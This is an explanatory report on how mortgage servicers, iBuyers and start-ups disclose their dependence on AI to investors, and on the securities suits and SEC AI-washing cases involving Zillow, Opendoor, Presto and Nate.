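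A servicer manages a mortgage after the lender has made it. It collects the payments, holds money for property taxes and insurance, and answers borrowers' questions. When borrowers fall behind, it considers changing the terms of the loan (a modification), and if nothing works it starts foreclosure. The servicer often works under contract for investors who own the loan, and may have to advance them the payments a borrower has missed and recover the money later.

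Onity, a Florida company that operates mainly under the name PHH Mortgage, was servicing about 1.4 million loans at the end of 2025, according to its 10-K for that year. It had about 4,300 employees, three quarters of them outside the United States, and it sends millions of communications in an average month.

Servicers can use AI at several points in this work. A chatbot can tell a borrower what she still owes. Speech software can transcribe and summarize her call. A model can predict which borrowers will miss a payment, so staff can call them first. Software can also read the pay slips in a request for hardship relief, and a model can then recommend or make a decision.

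The danger depends on the task. Suppose the software reads a borrower's monthly income of $3,200 as $8,200. She appears able to afford her payments, so the servicer refuses to lower them. An employee who compares the figure with her pay slip can correct the mistake in a few minutes, but without that check it may go uncorrected until foreclosure.

The servicer itself loses little when a faulty tool wrongly refuses borrowers relief. Onity's largest client paid it $78.5 million in 2025, 12% of Onity's servicing fees. That implies a total of about $650 million, or very roughly $470 a loan. If a tool wrongly refused relief to 1,000 borrowers and Onity lost the fees on all those loans, its servicing fees would fall by about $470,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the total.

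The sum becomes material only if another party intervenes. Onity warns that if it breaches its servicing agreements, it may have to buy back loans or compensate investors. It could also lose its approval to work for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

Onity has already had a similar problem without AI. In 2014, New York's financial regulator found that systems at Onity, then called Ocwen, had backdated letters to borrowers, and investors learned of the problem from the regulator. Some denials of loan modifications were dated more than 30 days before Ocwen mailed them, so the borrowers' 30 days to appeal had already run out.

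In its latest 10-K, the company gives wrongly dated letters as its example of an error that could be "repeated or compounded" before anyone finds it. It describes this as a possibility, but the 2014 case has been public for so long that the wording can hardly mislead anyone. An AI tool that misreads pay slips would repeat or compound its mistakes in the same way.

### Onity: a named software supplier and unnamed AI

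Onity tells investors it tries to set itself apart from competitors with technology that includes AI-based tools "to anticipate and resolve consumer needs". "Resolve" could mean that a chatbot finds a tax form or that a model decides on hardship relief.

Onity's risk factors discuss AI mostly in terms of privacy. Employees use generative AI for "some of their work", and Onity warns that this could bring compliance costs, investigations and lawsuits because privacy laws restrict what staff may do with personal data in such tools. It adds that being unable to use generative AI could make the business less efficient and put it at a disadvantage. That last point concerns dependence on AI, but the passage gives no estimate of how much efficiency Onity could lose. It also doesn't discuss the risk of an AI tool giving borrowers wrong answers.

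A separate line on "model risk" comes closer. Onity makes decisions using models whose outputs "may be incorrect or misused", and its risk department oversees how the business manages them. This would cover an AI model that screens hardship requests, but it would equally cover a formula for valuing the company's servicing contracts, so it is poor evidence that Onity uses such an AI model.

Onity discloses much more about its ordinary software. It services loans on MSP, a system supplied by Black Knight, and says it is "highly dependent" on it. The seven-year contract expires in 2026, with automatic renewals. Moving the loans to another system would be difficult, costly and time-consuming, and would probably draw scrutiny from regulators. Onity doesn't estimate how much a move would cost or how long it would take, but investors learn who supplies the system, how much Onity depends on it, and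 how hard it would be to replace.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. Onity would struggle to collect a payment without MSP, whereas its staff may be able to do without its AI tools for a week. But this kind of disclosure can miss a company's dependence on AI, because a software supplier can add AI to a system its customers already rely on, and the customers would not have to change their warnings about the supplier.

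### Rocket: doubled capacity

Rocket Companies, the Detroit owner of Rocket Mortgage, makes much larger claims. It bought the servicer Mr. Cooper in October 2025 and now services close to 10 million loans, with $2.1 trillion outstanding. In its *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Varun Krishna tells shareholders that the company "structurally doubled the capacity of our production team through technology" in the fourth quarter and is laying the foundation for "infinite capacity".

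Taken literally, the first claim is a measure of dependence. If technology doubled what the team can handle, the same team without it could handle about half as many loans. Few companies come this close to giving investors a number. But Krishna does not define capacity, which may be well above the number of loans the team makes, and he credits "technology", which includes ordinary software as well as AI.

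Quartr's *Rocket Companies (RKT) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) attributes Rocket's record results in early 2026 to "AI, tech, and major acquisitions", but here too, nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the three causes.

Rocket Companies' *2024 10-K* dates from a year before the claim about capacity, so its warnings describe a slightly different business. It warns that issues with the use of AI could lead to legal action, damage the company's reputation "or otherwise materially harm our business", which is boilerplate that would fit almost any company. It also says that Rocket "may increasingly rely on AI". By then the company already had a tool that transcribed and analyzed clients' calls.

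A third warning is better because it explains how a technical failure would cause a loss. Rocket warns that if technology malfunctions or works unexpectedly, it could have to buy back defective loans. Lenders that sell mortgages promise the buyer that each loan meets certain standards. If software misreads an applicant's income and the loan doesn't meet those standards, the buyer can require the lender to buy it back.

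Rocket made $130.4 billion of mortgages in 2025. Suppose faulty document-reading software put defects into 0.5% of them, or $652 million. If Rocket had to buy back all of these loans and resold them at a 10% discount, it would lose about $65 million, roughly 1% of its adjusted revenue of $6.9 billion. This potential loss gives Rocket a reason to test the software even if it tells shareholders nothing. That incentive only partly protects borrowers, because loan buyers can return bad loans but have no reason to complain when Rocket turns away a good applicant.

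Rocket's suppliers are hard to identify from its accounts. A note in its 10-K for 2025 reports $914 million of purchase commitments that Rocket cannot cancel, mainly for apps and websites, cloud computing, networks and marketing, but does not show how much is for AI. The call-analysis tool was announced on Amazon's press site, which suggests that Amazon's cloud business was involved in the tool.

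| | Onity's AI tools | Onity's servicing system | Rocket's production technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the work | "Some" of employees' work | "Highly dependent" | Capacity "doubled" |
| Supplier | Not given with the claims | Black Knight | Not given with the claim |
| Error rate | Not given with the claims | Not given with the warning | Not given with the claim |
| Fallback | Less efficient without generative AI | Another system, with difficulty and delay | Not given with the claim |

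### What the rules for loan pools ask

Investors in a pool of loans depend far more directly on how someone chose and serviced those loans than shareholders in Onity or Rocket do, because an AI tool is only one influence among hundreds on a whole company. Typically, a lender or an intermediary transfers several thousand loans to a trust, which sells bonds called asset-backed securities and pays the bondholders from the borrowers' repayments.

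Suppose a pool holds $200 million of loans, and the holders of $10 million of junior bonds bear the first losses beyond those already allowed for. A model predicted that 8% of the balance would default, but 10% does, and nothing is recovered. The extra loss is $4 million, or 40% of the junior bonds. A large bank holding the same loans might never mention a loss of that size. Under the materiality test in *Basic*, the same fact about the model can therefore matter far more to the pool's investors than to the bank's.

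Public offerings of these securities have their own disclosure rules in Regulation AB, part of Regulation S-K. The rules do not mention AI either, but they require much more disclosure about how the work was done.

Item 1111 requires the issuer to describe the criteria that the lender used to approve the loans, including known changes to the criteria and the extent to which anyone could override them. If some loans fell short of the criteria, the issuer must disclose how, provide data on those loans, and state who let them into the pool and why.

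Disclosing exceptions works well for fixed criteria. If a lender requires a credit score of 660 and 300 of 10,000 loans fall below it, investors will see the 300. But if the criterion is approval by the lender's model, every loan in the pool meets it, including those the model approved by mistake, so there are no exceptions to disclose. Investors would learn more from the rule on disclosing changes to the criteria. A lender that replaced its model halfway through the year would have trouble denying that it had changed its criteria. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer data counts as a change, although it can alter just as many decisions.

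The issuer must also review the loans carefully enough to have reasonable assurance that the prospectus describes them accurately. That review can establish that the model approved the loans as the prospectus states, but it need not test how well the model predicts default.

Item 1110 covers originators, the lenders that made the loans. The prospectus generally has to name any originator of at least 10% of the pool. For any originator of at least 20%, it must also describe the lending program and, where material, the approval criteria. In an arrangement like Upstart's, the bank is the originator, and Upstart might be the sponsor, the company that organizes the pool. A firm that only licensed a model to the bank would be neither, so Item 1110 would not require the prospectus to name it.

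Item 1108 requires the issuer to describe the main servicers and their experience, as well as any other servicer on whose work the pool's performance is "materially dependent". The issuer must also report material changes over the past three years in the servicers' policies or procedures. If a servicer had recently handed the review of hardship requests to a model, the issuer would probably have to report that change.

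Item 1108 also requires disclosure of any arrangements for a back-up servicer, a second company that takes over if the first one fails or is dismissed. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring disclosure of a fallback, but it does not specifically cover what a servicer would do if its own model stopped working.

Unlike the other items, Item 1122 requires a check on operations. Each year the servicer must assess its work against a list of standards, and an accounting firm must report on the assessment. Under these standards, for example, the servicer must record borrowers' payments within two business days, monitor any outside firm that does a material part of the work, and follow the contract's timetable for hardship plans and foreclosures.

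One of these standards requires that changes to a loan's terms be "made, reviewed and approved by authorized personnel". Software is not personnel, so a servicer that let a model grant modifications without human approval might have to report that it had broken the standard. It could avoid this by having an employee approve each modification, and would probably satisfy the wording even if that employee approved 400 a day. The standard does not cover refusals, because a refusal leaves the loan's terms unchanged. A servicer that wrongly turned down 1,000 hardship requests could still pass its annual check if it handled them on time and followed the contract's procedures.

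### Where the rules do not reach

These rules apply to few new home mortgages. Onity sells most of the loans it makes into pools backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government agency Ginnie Mae, and securities from these pools are exempt from SEC registration. Sponsors of other home-mortgage pools could register their securities but have stopped doing so. In September 2025, the SEC noted that there had been no public offerings of these securities since 2013 and asked for ideas on reviving them. Regulation AB now applies mainly to pools of car loans, credit-card debt and commercial mortgages.

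It does not cover the pools of the best-known AI lenders. Upstart and Pagaya, a competitor whose models assess applications that partner lenders pass on, have sold their pools privately under SEC Rule 144A, which allows unregistered resales to large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities. Some of the loans never become securities, because investment funds buy them directly by contract.

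A buyer under Rule 144A usually gets an offering memorandum that looks much like a prospectus, often with data on individual loans. A rating agency may publish a report on the pool, and the buyer later gets regular figures on payments and defaults. The sponsor can follow Regulation AB's list but does not have to. In 2010 the SEC proposed giving buyers of private pools a right to the information that a public offering would contain, but it never adopted the proposal.

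Large buyers can bargain for more information. A fund about to spend $300 million can ask how the lender's earlier loans performed under each version of the model, and can refuse to buy if it dislikes the answer. The fund may well get better information this way than it would through Item 1111. But only the fund gets the answer, so it doesn't help the lender's ordinary shareholders, researchers or borrowers.

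A little information becomes public even for private pools. If the bonds will carry a credit rating and the sponsor or the bank selling them hires an outside firm to check the loans, the SEC requires the sponsor or bank to publish the firm's findings. The firm usually compares the sponsor's data with the loan documents for a sample of loans. This can catch an interest rate listed as 17.5% when the contract rate is 15.7%, but it doesn't test whether the model should have charged 22%.

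Pagaya has raised much of its money through prefunded pools, in which investors pay first and the trust buys loans over the following months. Investors cannot inspect loans that do not exist yet. They can set limits, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum share of long-term loans, but within those limits they rely on Pagaya's model to choose the loans. Regulation AB allows only 25% of a public offering's proceeds to be set aside for later purchases, so a pool that bought most of its loans after the offering could not use the regulation.

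Buyers in private offerings also have weaker legal claims. Section 11 does not apply where there is no registration statement. Under *Macquarie*, these buyers can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) only over false statements and half-truths. They may therefore have no federal claim if an offering memorandum omits a recent change of model, unless the omission makes something else in the memorandum misleading.

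Investors can protect themselves by contract instead. The most effective terms may be those that make the lender pay for its model's mistakes, such as Upstart's promises to compensate some investors. These promises give Upstart a direct reason to avoid underestimating risk, but they don't discourage it from rejecting good borrowers, because loans to rejected applicants never enter a pool.

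## Zillow and Opendoor: home buying by pricing algorithm

Zillow and Opendoor bought houses with their own money at prices that came largely from a model, so they risked large losses if the model was wrong. Shareholders later sued both companies over their statements about these models. Opendoor settled for $39 million, and Zillow has agreed to pay $212.5 million. Both cases concern pre-2023 systems that estimated house prices, and neither involves a chatbot or an AI agent.

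### How a small error becomes a large loss

In iBuying, a company buys a house with a cash offer to the homeowner, renovates it and resells it. The company's model has to predict the resale price, which is harder than estimating what the house is worth today.

In November 2021, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in the shareholders' case. Zillow also admitted that it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses. Its average overpayment was 5% to 7%. At $400,000 each, 18,000 houses cost $7.2 billion, so the total overpayment comes to between $360 million and $504 million.

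A company's high and low estimates of home values usually don't cancel out, because homeowners choose which offers to accept. Suppose 1,000 houses are worth $400,000 each to the company, and its model sets offers $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the rest.

| Invented figures | Offers $20,000 too high | Offers $20,000 too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers made | 500 | 500 |
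| Offers accepted | 400 | 100 |
| Overpaid or saved | $8 million overpaid | $2 million saved |

The company now owns 500 houses and has overpaid by $6 million, or 3% of their value, even though the model's average error was zero. If the company then raises all its offers to win more sellers, or the housing market weakens before it can resell, it loses more on every house.

### What Zillow told investors

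Zillow, best known for its property websites, started buying houses in 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. It told investors that its experience with pricing algorithms gave it an advantage over competitors, and it aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month. By early 2021 it had fallen behind those competitors.

On August 5, 2021, Zillow announced that its home purchases had more than doubled in one quarter. It credited strong demand and better pricing models, including the "neural Zestimate", a neural network that estimates a home's value from its features, location and local market. It also cited "progress" in strengthening its pricing models and "largely durable operational improvements". Zillow's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) quotes both phrases in the company's defense.

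The program ended less than three months later. On October 17, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying houses until the end of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a renovation backlog caused by shortages of labor and supplies. On October 31, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow was listing many of its houses for less than it had paid. On November 1, Bloomberg reported that Zillow planned to sell 7,000 houses. On November 2, Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers and laying off a quarter of its workforce.

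Zillow also announced a $304 million write-down on houses it had bought in the third quarter, and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on fourth-quarter purchases, according to Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm that represents the shareholders. The $569 million figure in some court papers is the write-down plus the highest estimate of the fourth-quarter loss. Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days, as Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*.

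Management explained that Zillow could not predict house prices "to a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business". This was an unusually frank admission about a model, but investors had already heard much of the bad news from journalists and analysts. Zillow later argued that KeyBanc's report contained only information that was already public. If so, outsiders could check the model's results house by house by comparing Zillow's purchase and asking prices. People outside Upstart could not similarly check its models' results for rejected applicants.

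### Project Ketchup

The shareholders blame people more than the pricing algorithm. Their lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger, alleges that Zillow started a program called Project Ketchup to catch up with competitors. Zillow Offers had originally set prices using an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. Under Project Ketchup, managers began adding "overlays" that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%, or $28,000 on a $400,000 house.

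According to Jaeger, these higher offers explain why purchases doubled. He also alleges that Zillow cut renovation work on each house and the rates it paid contractors. Many contractors took on less work or refused new jobs, so houses that Zillow had overpaid for sat unsold. If he is right, the company's October explanation was incomplete, because Zillow had done much to cause the shortage of contractors.

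The average overpayment of 5% to 7% is close to the size of the overlays. Jaeger relies on this match, which suggests that the overlays caused the overpayment but doesn't prove it. Suppose a house will resell for $400,000. Zillow would pay $424,000 for it if the algorithm estimated $400,000 and a manager added 6%, or if the algorithm estimated $424,000 and no manager changed it. Zillow should have restrained its managers in the first case and retested its model in the second.

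Zillow describes the overlays as manual adjustments that helped its pricing respond to volatile house prices. It says it did improve its models, but that later data showed the improvement was too small to make the business viable. This account could also be true. A manager who knows that an algorithm lags behind a rising market may be right to add to its prices, but wrong to keep doing so once the market slows.

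In either version, investors who heard about better models in August had a poor understanding of how Zillow set its offers. The company's results depended on both the algorithm and a staff decision to bid above it using overlays. Someone worried about AI dependence would have studied the accuracy of the neural Zestimate and missed the overlays.

### The rulings

The first important decision came on December 7, 2022, when the district court refused to dismiss most of the case. According to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* (2022), the court held that Zillow's praise for its algorithms could have been a half-truth that misled investors if people were in fact adjusting the prices.

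Zillow replied that it had told investors it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market". A reader who knew about the overlays might recognize them in that phrase, but the court did not think other readers would learn from it that Zillow was relying less on automation.

The court also rejected the puffery defense for phrases such as "back on track", because an investor could check whether they were true. It dismissed the claim over one statement, about improvements Zillow expected to be "durable", because that statement was a protected forecast.

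To show intent, the plaintiffs relied on former employees, who said that staff widely knew about the overlays and that senior executives attended meetings where they were discussed. One recalled an executive saying, when asked about the backlog, that Zillow would clear it by "slowing down or stopping purchases". The court also found it hard to believe that the chief executive knew nothing about how Zillow's home-buying business set its prices, since the business brought in 60% of the company's revenue and he had returned to the company to run it.

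The parties next disputed whether investors could sue as a class. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor must have relied on the false statement, and proving this separately for thousands of people would be impractical. *Basic v. Levinson* therefore lets courts presume that buyers relied on the market price, which reflects what the company has said publicly. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price.

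Jaeger claimed that the August statements had kept Zillow's share price from falling, not that they had raised it. His evidence was the fall in the price when bad news came out in October and November. Zillow answered that this news never mentioned overlays, so the fall could not show how investors would have reacted to learning about them.

Zillow reasonably argued that investors who sell because a company is closing its largest business are not necessarily reacting to how it had set its prices. It also pointed to seven earlier occasions when analysts had reported its forecasting problems and the share price had not fallen. But if courts fully accepted this argument, the less a company revealed in its final explanation, the better protected it would be.

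In August 2024, the district court certified a class of people who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the certification a year later in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025). The judges found it sufficient that the November announcements had "revealed new information showing the extent of Zillow's home-pricing struggles". The ruling is non-precedential, so it does not bind courts in later cases.

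Zillow had also tried to disqualify Jaeger as the class's representative, partly because he testified that he trusted the Zestimate and did not care how the algorithm worked. The district court saw no contradiction, since he had not said that he knew about the overlays. His testimony shows that some investors depend on a company's model but have little interest in how it works.

On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). That decision left the class in place without endorsing the lower courts' reasoning. Zillow announced the $212.5 million settlement on October 28. Insurance will cover about $48 million, so Zillow will pay about $164 million. The total is more than 12 times the median securities settlement in 2025. Zillow did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval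 when announced. If the judge approves it, no court will decide whether the August statements were false.

### Opendoor

Opendoor, another iBuyer, went public in December 2020 by merging with a blank-check company, a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. It sold more shares in a public offering in February 2021. Investors sued in federal court in Arizona in 2022.

Investors alleged that Opendoor's offering documents and later statements misled them about its pricing algorithm, including the algorithm's ability to adjust to market conditions, according to Claim Depot's *Opendoor $39 Million Securities Class Action Settlement*. Mortgage Professional America's *Opendoor agrees to $39m payout in securities class action* reports that, according to the plaintiffs, Opendoor also claimed its AI-powered pricing let it buy and sell homes more profitably. The investors say they lost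 money when information correcting these statements came out.

An iBuyer's results depend heavily on how quickly its model adjusts to price changes. Consider a hypothetical company that buys 2,000 houses a month at about $350,000 each when prices start falling by 1% a month. If its model takes three months to adjust, the company overpays by about 1% in the first month, 2% in the second and 3% in the third. The overpayment totals $42 million for the quarter, not counting any further fall in prices before the houses are resold. A company that says "Our algorithm adjusts to the market" is therefore making a claim about the central risk of its business, which investors could later test against actual sales.

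Opendoor denied wrongdoing. It settled to avoid the "burden, expense, uncertainty, distraction, and risk of further litigation", according to a court filing quoted in Inman's *Opendoor reaches 39m settlement in pricing algorithm suit* (2025). Judge Michael Liburdi gave final approval on January 7, 2026, and awarded the lawyers $9.75 million in fees and about $503,000 in expenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). That left about $28.7 million before distribution costs. Claim Depot put the payment at roughly three cents a share.

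The settlement covers investors whose shares trace back to the documents for the merger or the February 2021 offering. According to Kessler Topaz, it also covers people who bought Opendoor shares from December 21, 2020 to November 3, 2022. Investors suing under Section 11 do not have to prove intent, because the company is asking the public for money and knows far more about itself than the buyers do. In return, they must show that their shares came from that offering. Someone who bought on the open market in 2022 would have had trouble showing this and would usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5 instead.

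Section 11 also makes the banks that sell an offering liable unless they show that they investigated the company's claims with reasonable care. Law360 lists Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Barclays among the companies in the Opendoor case. The risk of liability gives a bank reason to ask how an algorithm performed in past downturns before helping to sell the shares. This may be the most direct safety pressure in the case, because it applies before investors buy. The bank may still care more about the wording of the prospectus than about the model, since deleting a boast is much easier than fixing an algorithm.

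In a separate suit, Samhita Gera, an investor suing on Opendoor's behalf, made similar allegations about the algorithm and settled in return for corporate reforms. A judge approved the deal in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor Backers, Board, ‘SPAC King’ Get Final OK on Reform Deal* (2025). Such reforms could cover how a board supervises a model, or only how the company checks its public statements. Reforms limited to public statements would protect shareholders from another misleading claim but would not make the prices more accurate.

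### What the lawsuits added to the filings

The Zillow case brought out more about internal practice. What follows compares Jaeger's allegations, which no court has tested at trial, with what Zillow had told investors by the day it closed its home-buying business.

| Question | Zillow's public account | Jaeger's allegations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did Zillow set its offers? | With improved pricing models | Managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price |
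| Why did purchases double? | Better models and strong demand | Higher offers |
| Why did renovations fall behind? | Shortages of labor and supplies | Zillow cut contractors' rates and work, and many turned jobs down |
| What did executives know? | No mention of overlays | Overlays came up in meetings they attended |

Investors could not have learned from Zillow's praise for its algorithms how the company divided work between the model and its staff. The lawsuit was not the first source of this information. Zillow argued in the appeal that the overlays came to light on November 9 and 17, 2021, and investors first sued on November 16. The plaintiffs added the size of the overlays, the reason for them, and former employees' accounts of who knew about them. Much of this was in the complaint they filed in May 2022, six months after Zillow had closed the business. The court's first substantive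 ruling came seven months after the complaint, and the settlement came nearly five years after the first suit. The Opendoor case took more than three years.

Zillow had shut down its system by then, so the court papers could not make it safer, but they could still help other companies that let staff override a model's prices, and investors in those companies. The papers are mostly public, but few people will read them all. The record on the class question runs to more than 1,000 pages, according to Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026). The two class rulings do not include the algorithm's error rate or the number of houses Zillow bought with an overlay, figures that a trial might have produced.

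Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must show what executives knew. This requirement makes it harder for them to win, but it may have made the Zillow case more informative, because the plaintiffs looked for former employees who could describe how the company actually set its prices. An investor who relies only on Section 11 has less need for such witnesses.

Shareholders sued over the overlays only because Zillow lost money on the houses. If house prices had risen faster in late 2021, Zillow might have resold the same houses at a profit, and shareholders would have had no reason to sue, even though managers would have been overriding the algorithm just as often.

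## Presto and Nate: enforcement against false claims of automation

Zillow and Opendoor did have pricing models, and shareholders sued over how well they worked. The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned companies whose AI did far less than they claimed. The SEC brought the first two in March 2024, against investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI could spot companies and trends before they "make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these claims false and misleading. Without admitting or denying the findings, Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

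The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act, which is separate from the two laws that govern companies selling shares. Later in 2024 it also charged people who had raised money for their own companies: the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, in June, and the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, in September. Kubient had told investors in its initial public offering that its AI prevented about 300% more ad fraud than rival products. According to the SEC, Kubient had analyzed no real data to support that figure.

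### Presto's drive-through assistant

Presto Automation, a California company, sold technology to restaurants. Most of its revenue came from a tablet for paying at the table, but as it prepared to go public it promoted Presto Voice, which used speech recognition to take drive-through orders. Presto listed on Nasdaq in September 2022 by merging with a blank-check company. In January 2025 it settled SEC charges over Presto Voice. StoneTurn, a consultancy, calls the case the first AI-washing action against a public company.

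From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology that another company owned and operated. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC order that settled the case, identifies the company as Hi Auto but mostly calls it "Supplier A". Presto described the technology to investors as "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". One press release mentioned Hi Auto as a partner in developing the product, but the SEC found that the release did not tell investors how heavily Presto relied on Hi Auto.

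Presto began developing its own version in early 2022 and installed it for new customers from September. Software turned the driver's words into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software then read a confirmation back to the driver. The system could not process any order without the worker. Yet in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

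Presto also reported to investors "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest Presto Voice customer, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Both measures counted human intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. If staff stepped in on 50 of 1,000 orders, the non-intervention rate would be 95%, even if people outside the restaurant had helped with the other 950.

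| Invented restaurant, 1,000 orders | First version of Presto's own technology | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders in which restaurant staff step in | 50 | 50 |
| Orders that off-site workers enter | 1,000 | 700 |
| "Non-intervention" rate, as Presto counted it | 95% | 95% |
| Orders the software completes alone | 0 | At most 300 |

The reported rate is the same in both columns, so investors could not tell from it how much of the work the AI did. Some Presto executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that the company was advertising 95% accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

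### The supplier and the workers

The SEC treated Presto's failure to disclose its supplier, Hi Auto, as separate from its exaggerated claims of automation. Presto had depended on Hi Auto for every unit it had installed, and it continued to use Hi Auto's technology at its largest Presto Voice customer even after it had its own technology. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank read an incomplete account of this arrangement in a Presto filing and asked whether the company could continue to serve that customer if Hi Auto ended the relationship. The SEC cited their question as a sign that the missing information was material.

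The order is unusual in addressing that question about AI dependence, but its legal basis was narrower. The SEC relied mainly on Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids raising money through false statements or half-truths. It did not accuse Presto of breaching Item 101 or any other item of Regulation S-K. "Our technology" was a half-truth because Presto left out whose technology it was. If Presto had written only that its product "uses speech recognition", the SEC would have had a much harder case over the undisclosed supplier.

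The order also concerns hidden dependence on people. The SEC objected only to Presto hiding its human workers, not to its employing them. If a network fault had cut off the call centers, the first version of Presto's system would have stopped taking orders. Investors who read that it had eliminated human order-takers could not have known to ask about this risk. The workers were arguably the system's best safety feature, since a person handled every order.

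Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In its October 2023 annual report, it named Hi Auto and disclosed the off-site workers. In November it reported that people had to intervene in "over 70%" of orders. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few sites testing the new version, and that people intervened in every order at most of the others. It also disclosed that the non-intervention rate for its own technology averaged 85%, well below the 95% it had advertised. Over about two months, Presto told its investors more about who supplied its AI and how much work people did than Onity or Rocket has told theirs about AI.

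Presto paid no fine. In a summary of the case, the SEC (2025) credits the company's cooperation and remedial efforts. The order adds that the agency considered Presto's financial condition, which was dire. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024, and a week before the order, Presto completed the sale of its assets to a group that included one of its lenders (Verdict Foodservice, *Presto Automation completes sale of assets to Remus Capital-led consortium*, 2025). A fine would probably have reduced what remained for creditors and shareholders, including some shareholders Presto had misled.

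### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a New York start-up, in 2018. Its app was supposed to use AI to complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap, by choosing the size, entering the payment details and confirming the order. On April 9, 2025, the SEC sued Saniger and federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against him. He has pleaded not guilty in the criminal case, and no court has tested the allegations below.

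In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger for the app's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the app's target customers and the sites they used most. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), workers, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate closed its next round of fundraising, an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

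Saniger qualified his reply by giving the figure for "the automation piece only" and assuming a user base that represented the whole world. His lawyers could argue that he was describing one component under ideal conditions. But the investor had asked about the rate "today" and about when a person had to step in, so even on the most charitable reading, Saniger answered a clear question poorly.

Saniger raised more than $42 million, about $34 million of it in the 2021 round, and sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors. None of the main investors got any money back. As with Zillow, journalists reported the problem well before it reached the courts. In June 2022, the news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company then failed to complete another funding round and closed in January 2023.

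Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal dashboard, but Saniger restricted access to it and told employees that the data was a trade secret, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC adds that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. Professional investors are supposed to be able to protect themselves by asking for information that the public does not get. Nate's investors asked, and one tried the app, but a successful test purchase looks much the same whether software or a hidden worker completes it.

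By mid-2026 neither case had reached trial. Quinn Emanuel reports that Saniger, who lives in Spain, agreed to return without fighting extradition and was released on a $250,000 bond. The criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for November 5. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to deliver the papers in Spain under an international treaty, and its first conference was due in late June. The criminal charges, one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carry a maximum of 20 years in prison.

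The firm considers this the first AI disclosure case to head for trial rather than settlement. Because the earlier companies settled without admitting anything, nobody has had to argue in court over how wrong an automation claim must be before it becomes fraud. A jury might find Nate easy to decide, since the claimed 93% is so far from zero. The case would give other companies less guidance about a claim of 90% when the true figure is 75%.

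### How the law reaches a private company

Nate never listed its shares, so it filed no annual reports and none of the Regulation S-K items applied to it. The antifraud laws still applied, because they cover private companies' securities too, including shares that a start-up sells to a venture fund. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act prohibits fraud in the offer or sale of securities, and Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, together with Rule 10b-5, prohibits fraud in connection with their purchase or sale.

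The SEC had used these laws against technology start-ups before the AI boom. In 2018 it charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which had raised more than $700 million on claims about its own analyzer while running most samples on modified machines made by other companies. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the Joonko case as the first time the SEC applied the laws to AI-washing in private fundraising.

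The SEC also has less to prove than investors in some of these cases. Under Section 17(a)(2), which it used against Presto, it only has to show negligence, while an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to show something close to intent.

A private company therefore need not disclose its model to the public, but it may not lie about it in a pitch. Nisli (2026), in a Berkeley law journal, argues that the AI label has become a "pricing mechanism", because a start-up's valuation rises as it exaggerates what its AI can do. Antifraud laws limit this exaggeration, but they don't require a private company to disclose what would happen if its model failed, and its pitch materials usually stay private unless someone sues.

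### Enforcement in 2026

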